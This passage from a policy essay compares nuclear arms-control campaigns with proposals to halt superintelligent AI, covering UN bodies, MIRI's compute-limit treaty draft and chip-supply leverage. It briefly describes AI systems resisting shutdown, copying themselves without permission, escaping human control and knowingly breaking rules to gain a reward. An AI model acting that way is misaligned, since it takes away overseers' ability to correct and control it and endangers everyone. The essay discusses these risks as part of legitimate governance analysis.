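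Browne compares the danger to nuclear war in scale, but he expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a bomb can do. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely unlikely. He says leading AI scientists are telling governments the opposite about superintelligence, because they know of no way to control it.

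He appeals to both humanity's survival and British sovereignty in the same article. He argues that a country that cannot control an AI system has lost its independence to it, so a ban would also serve the national interest. This could persuade ministers who would not give up an advantage for the sake of humanity in general. But they already use "AI sovereignty" to mean a country having its own capable AI, which is an argument for building more of it.

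A British ban would have some practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google could move the research abroad. Britain has not adopted one. Its AI Security Institute, which Browne praises, tests companies' models only with their consent. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said the institute's work would concentrate on crime and national security.

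Browne and Miotti both point to wider political support. In October 2025, Browne and more than 800 other prominent people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public consents. The signatories also included Steve Bannon, who once advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama on national security. Miotti says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers support binding limits on the most powerful AI. Most are not ministers, and no government has yet proposed a treaty setting such limits in response.

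### The UN panel, the dialogue and the call for red lines

Governments have done more to build institutions for studying and discussing AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how discussion of AI spread across many forums in 2025, both within and outside the UN. That August the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations.

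The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They can summarise evidence but are not supposed to tell governments what to do. In the dialogue, governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI, so neither is a forum for the debate about autonomous weapons.

The states that supported these bodies had different concerns. Many developing countries worried at least as much about being left without computing power, skills and a say in the rules as about losing control of AI. They can reasonably want more access to the technology and more protection from it, but wanting both makes it harder to present the dialogue as a response to a common danger.

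The United States objected even to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against and Russia and China in favour. China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, so it has its own reasons to support forums that the United States avoids.

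The Assembly set the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither meeting can adopt binding rules. The panel may be more useful to campaigners if it gives governments an agreed account of AI's dangers, as the humanitarian conferences did for nuclear weapons.

Campaigners asked for something firmer in September 2025, when the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations supported it. A French AI safety centre, CeSIA, organised the call with two partners. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

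The signatories asked governments to reach an agreement with effective enforcement by the end of 2026, but they did not call for a ban on superintelligence itself or commit themselves to a fixed list of limits. This made the call easier to sign, as similar vagueness had done for the Humanitarian Pledge. With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The organisers' examples also included autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and the Geneva conference has put off the question of binding rules on those weapons until at least 2028.

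## Which lessons carry over from nuclear weapons to AI?

Small states have won a nuclear ban that no nuclear-armed state accepts, and they have not overcome opposition from Russia and the United States on autonomous weapons. No government has proposed a treaty against superintelligence. People who want one can draw very different lessons from this record. One is that weak states wrote the law on nuclear weapons and should now do the same for AI. Another is that the weapons still exist, so any agreement must begin with the United States and China. A third is that advocates should stop asking great powers for sacrifices and draft rules that those powers already have reasons to want.

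### Start now

The argument for starting at once is mostly an inference from the nuclear record, although Browne's proposal that Britain ban superintelligence first comes close to making it. The nuclear coalition went from one sentence in an NPT document to a treaty in seven years. But it began 65 years after Hiroshima, when nine states had arsenals and alliances depended on them. A coalition on AI could write its rules before anyone has the technology it wants to ban.

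*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that early rules would be good. Governments rarely agree on demanding rules while a technology is new, because they do not know what they stand to gain or lose from it and only a few of them can build it. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the first rules, which become more binding without changing much in substance. The article's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology.

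If this is right, a vague first treaty on AI could stay vague for decades. The Humanitarian Initiative could use loose wording in its joint statements because everyone understood that they were not law. A coalition that put similar wording into a treaty might never get the chance to make it more precise.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the best reason to hurry. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the discovery of more efficient training methods and the creation of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, so he wants governments to take fairly cheap steps early, such as tracking AI chips.

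However, most of those chips are in American data centres. Barnett's argument is therefore a weak reason to start with Austria or Mexico, though it is a good reason to start soon.

### Start with Washington and Beijing

Barnett's colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) have drafted a treaty that begins with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They think the two countries together have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state.

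The draft limits the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of both.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and impose export controls and sanctions on non-members.

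Sears's theory supports this approach, since he thought claims made on humanity's behalf succeed when the great powers agree on the danger. The closest nuclear precedent is the NPT. In August 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the treaty, and other governments then had to bargain for the disarmament promise in Article VI. Superpower sponsorship helped the NPT reach 191 parties and also helps explain why five of them kept their weapons.

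MIRI's draft would be fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would give something up on the first day. But they would also be the founding members of the council that runs the agreement, and the council could admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". All other states would be bound by rules that a few powers could change, and the nuclear coalition complained about much the same thing.

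Scher and colleagues admit that neither government wants such an agreement, and suggest working up to it in stages, beginning with exchanges of information. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that bitter rivals unite when a threat is bad enough, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Hitler.

That comparison is less comforting than it looks, because these rivals cooperated only after a common enemy had attacked. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until German troops crossed the border in June 1941. China's Nationalists and Communists, another of MIRI's examples, suspended their civil war only after Japan had taken Manchuria. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, it will be too late for governments to start cooperating after an attack.

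Somebody would therefore have to change minds in Washington and Beijing first, and small states might help with that. In less than two years, Norway, Mexico and Austria used a series of conferences to present an agreed body of evidence about nuclear weapons to most of the world's governments. A similar series on AI could target American and Chinese officials and voters, with no vote at the end. This is speculation, and the nuclear conferences are not very encouraging, since they persuaded a large majority of governments but none of the nuclear-armed states.

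### Write rules the great powers already want

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, recommends a more modest approach in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs in July 2026. He thinks governments can borrow red lines, thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control, but not its inspections, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. He argues that even the strongest form of the proposal for a pause, a conditional slowdown limited to the most capable systems, would fail because each side would give up an advantage today without being able to check that its rival was doing the same.

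Amir therefore wants norms that benefit each government whatever its rivals do. His first example would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, with enough time and information to decide. His second would set up a direct line between the great powers for moments when an automated system raises an alarm. Middle powers would supply neutral wording, so that neither rival seemed to be giving in to the other.

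The origin of the NPT supports his argument, though he does not mention it. Ireland, a neutral country, began proposing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. Both superpowers came to want fewer nuclear-armed states, and a decade later Ireland's proposal became a treaty, but in a form that suited the superpowers.

His rule on lethal force is a harder case. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, so a commander's interest in human control depends heavily on what the enemy does. In Geneva, both Russia and the United States behaved as if binding limits on autonomous weapons would put them at some disadvantage. Nuclear launch fits his argument better. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, without needing a middle power to draft the commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is easy for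 a government to promise if it has no plan to give up that control.

Research on how to control AI may be a better candidate than either of Amir's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors think states could similarly share AI safety methods, even if every other form of cooperation failed. But a method for making AI do what its developers want also makes a better product, so companies may prefer to keep it secret.

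Rules of this kind could prevent an accidental war, which would be a considerable achievement. They would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and Amir does not claim they would. For people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, his list leaves out the main danger.

### How the two cases differ

The best lesson depends on how much AI resembles nuclear weapons. The last column of the table is an inference from the two records, not a published finding.

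| Feature | Nuclear weapons, 2010 | AI, 2026 | Effect on a coalition's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | Two destroyed cities and thousands of survivors | Real incidents, but the worst outcome is a forecast | Worse |
| Stage | Large, long-established arsenals | Superintelligence not yet built | Better, while it lasts |
| Owners | Nine governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| Benefits to people in coalition states | Very few | Many, and growing | Worse |
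| Verification | Inspectors can count missiles and nuclear material | Inspectors can find chips, but software is easy to copy | Worse over time |
| Leverage | Almost none | Parts of the chip supply chain | Better, if the holders will use it |

The nuclear coalition could bring Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor, to a conference, and nobody could call her story hypothetical. Nobody would survive human extinction to describe it, so campaigners on AI risk have to rely on smaller incidents and on expert opinion about the future. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Scher and colleagues cite an alarming result from a 2023 survey, in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform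 people at every task.

This difference will hurt AI campaigners most in the General Assembly, where the nuclear coalition's evidence won over more than a hundred governments. It matters less in Washington, since the nuclear-armed states accepted most of the evidence about harm and kept their weapons anyway. AI campaigners also have an unusual advantage because developers themselves talk publicly about the risk in terms that nobody running a nuclear arsenal uses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

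A coalition on AI risk has an advantage because superintelligence does not exist yet. The United States and the Soviet Union split over the Baruch Plan because neither would move first, but neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to dismantle. Both would be giving up the hope of building one, which should be easier than giving up a weapon they already have.

That advantage could vanish without warning. A state can take a warhead apart in front of inspectors, but Barnett considers verifying the deletion of an AI model an unsolved problem. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves many copies behind. A company may need 10,000 or more chips to train a leading model, but it can run the finished model on a handful. A ban would therefore be much harder to enforce if it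 came a year after the first dangerous model rather than a year before.

### Companies, users and lock-in

AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one way, because companies own it. The United States can order Google to stop a training run, whereas it could never order Russia to give up its missiles, and a single US law would reach most of the leading developers. Stigma might also work better on AI companies than on missile makers. Northrop Grumman has one customer that matters and doesn't need to be popular, but AI companies need private investors, millions of users and researchers from a fairly small pool, some of whom could be ashamed to work there. ICAN's theory may therefore suit AI companies better than the nuclear-armed states it was meant for, though nobody has tested this.

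Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. He mentions one that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. AI companies can use their own systems to persuade the public, which no arms manufacturer could do.

The benefits of AI are probably a bigger obstacle than the lobbying. When Kiribati joined the nuclear ban, nobody there had to give up anything they used. A coalition that restricted imports of American and Chinese AI services, as the middle-power plan on superintelligence would, could take away a nurse's translation tool or a programmer's coding assistant. Finland's return to landmines suggests that members may leave a ban if they come to think they need what it forbids. A ban limited to systems more powerful than today's would avoid much of this problem, and MIRI's draft lets people keep what they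 have.

Rendall thinks the lock-in that preserved nuclear weapons may happen again with AI if each new model brings immediate profits and adds only a small chance of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to companies climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung pays five times more than the last but the top one kills everybody.

One objection is that humanity may have to get through the danger from AI only once, while nuclear deterrence has to work every year. If researchers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, most of the danger would be over. Rendall doubts this, because researchers may have to solve the problem again for each new system, and a solution may not last. Rendall and colleagues also fear that early success would make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done. Lock-in could also come faster with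 AI than with nuclear weapons, because ordinary people use AI every day.

### How long inspectors could keep up

Amir and Scher's team seem to disagree about verification mostly because they are talking about different things. Amir is right that nobody can look at a model and see what it will do. Scher's team, like Miotti, wants to inspect the hardware, which is much harder to hide. Enemies have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, which Barnett cites, Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites.

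The difficulty is that developers need less and less hardware. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation required for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and training it would then need no approval under the draft. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range of estimates, a sixtyfold improvement a year, this would take less than 14 months.

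The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about two thirds each year as algorithms improve. Nuclear inspectors never faced a comparable fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips, although its researchers dislike the idea. Scher's team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the restrictions.

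### What the chip supply chain is worth

The nuclear coalition had almost nothing to withhold. Kazakhstan, which joined the ban, is the world's largest producer of uranium, but the main nuclear-armed states already have more weapons material than they need. On AI, some middle powers hold things that nobody can easily replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several:

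- The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits.
- TSMC in Taiwan is central to making and packaging the most advanced chips.
- A few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds Japan, whose companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps, and losing one input can halt production many steps later.

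MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing would not need every country to join. But a coalition without the United States would not control all three. American firms design the leading chips and run the largest cloud services, and ASML's chipmaking machines use light sources that it makes in California. The middle powers could stop much of the production, including their own, but could not sustain it without American help.

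The countries with the most leverage over AI are among those least willing to defy Washington, because they depend on it for their security. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection, and Taiwan relies on American arms. The Dutch also cast the only vote against the nuclear ban. So far these countries' leverage has mostly served American policy. The Dutch government, for example, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after pressure from Washington. Austria, Mexico and South Africa, which led the nuclear coalition, have very little leverage over AI.

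Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests a quite different use for this leverage. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence. Since the United States needs other liberal democracies to beat China, Forethought advises them to offer help in return for security. A Dutch or Korean minister might well prefer this to joining an embargo against an ally. But a country that makes such a bargain uses its leverage for itself and has less left to bring to a coalition.

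Using leverage also weakens it. Amir points out that the Chinese firm SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones within a year of tighter American export controls, and he takes this as proof that capability moves elsewhere when someone tries to block it. The proof is weaker than he suggests, because controls can slow a rival without stopping it, and a delay might be enough for a coalition that mainly wanted time. But existing data centres would keep running, so an embargo would do the most good before the dangerous system was nearly finished.

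### A danger to the nation or to humanity?

Governments are unlikely to use this leverage for humanity's sake if they see AI as a contest between nations. The best-known argument for that view is Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe.

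Gideon Futerman uses Sears's theory to criticise Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. In Sears's terms, the essay's referent object, meaning what must be protected, is the United States and the free world, and the threat is China. Futerman thinks such writing helps to create the race it describes, because a government that believes its survival depends on winning will not slow down even when it is ahead. He also complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause with almost no argument.

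Word counts show how Aschenbrenner frames the problem, but not that he is wrong about China. Futerman relies heavily on Sears, who counted a campaign as a failure when it did not do enough to reduce the danger. That definition makes it slightly too easy to conclude that national framing leads to failure, so the argument has to rest on the historical cases. Futerman's point about the pause is also dated. He thought superintelligence might be easy to forgo because only a huge government project could pay for it, but companies have since found very large sums without one.

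Rendall and colleagues criticize the plan itself for assuming that China would not strike first and that an American government with a lead would use it to improve safety. They also doubt that there is a race yet, because China's public statements and behavior do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that there is a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States. China's public statements are only modest evidence of what it would do with better chips, but if the race exists mainly in American speeches, it would be easier to call off.

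In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded passages by theme in a broader sample of 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the media. They found that official language depended a good deal on who was writing. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, 10.7% of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. The commission wrote about adversaries, chiefly China, while the White House wrote about risks to manage. Most of the scientists and technical groups, with exceptions such as Aschenbrenner, presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole.

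The study's sample is small and entirely American, its news coverage comes from CNN and the *New York Times*, and its official texts predate Donald Trump's second term. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a useful answer to Futerman when they argue that national securitization can be a step towards protecting everyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons for reasons of its own before it negotiated a ban with others. A rule that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models away from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the result depends on whether a government is more afraid of the technology or of its rival.

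AI may suit this approach better than nuclear weapons did. A government that owns nuclear weapons believes its own weapons protect it and its enemy's weapons endanger it, but a government that lost control of a superintelligence would be among the first victims of its own programme. Campaigners can therefore argue for restraint to an American general on national security grounds alone, which Kmentt could never do with nuclear weapons. This is an inference from the two cases, and the argument only works on a general who believes that loss of control is possible.

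Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to treat AI as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation, because talk of threats encourages secrecy and emergency powers. That approach suits reporting rules and safety tests, but it is hard to see how it could produce a worldwide halt.

### Threats on behalf of humanity

The nuclear ban and the middle-power plan on superintelligence both aim to protect everyone, but the ban's members reject deterrence, while the plan relies on deterrence through penalties that could end in the use of force. MIRI's draft would also allow states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if nothing else worked, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

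MIRI doesn't expect threats alone to be enough, because it thinks some governments and companies want advanced AI so badly that no penalty would deter them. In its view, a coalition therefore has to make building it impossible. That goes further than deterrence and would require even more power over other countries.

Kmentt objects to threats that endanger bystanders, so the contrast is not simple hypocrisy. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to kill millions of people who had no say in it, while an export control withholds equipment. Supporters of the nuclear ban also use pressure, since stigma is a kind of penalty. The penalties in the middle-power plan differ greatly in how much they endanger bystanders.

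Refusing to sell lithography machines would hurt some companies and their workers. A broad embargo would hurt ordinary people. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s hurt them so much that the UN afterwards preferred narrower sanctions. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, and everyone living downwind could then make Kmentt's complaint against the coalition.

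A coalition needs much more authority to enforce its rules on outsiders than to make rules for itself. The plan needs only a fifth of the world's people and output to take effect, so its members could begin punishing outsiders while four fifths of humanity had not agreed to anything. The nuclear ban, by contrast, binds only its 75 parties.

A defender of the plan could reasonably reply that the world is no more dangerous when Russia stays out of the nuclear ban than it was before. But if one country stays out of a ban on superintelligence and loses control of what it builds, everyone could die, including people who never agreed to the ban. On that view, a coalition without penalties would be useless, and requiring universal consent would let any government block a measure that everyone's survival depends on.

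The reply depends on the evidence that superintelligence would be so dangerous, and the states under threat would dispute that evidence. A coalition could make its claim to speak for humanity more believable by opening its own data centres to the same inspections first and by limiting its penalties to the goods it controls. It would then look more like the nuclear coalition, but with some bargaining power. It would be weaker than its designers want, and a superpower that already had enough chips could ignore it.
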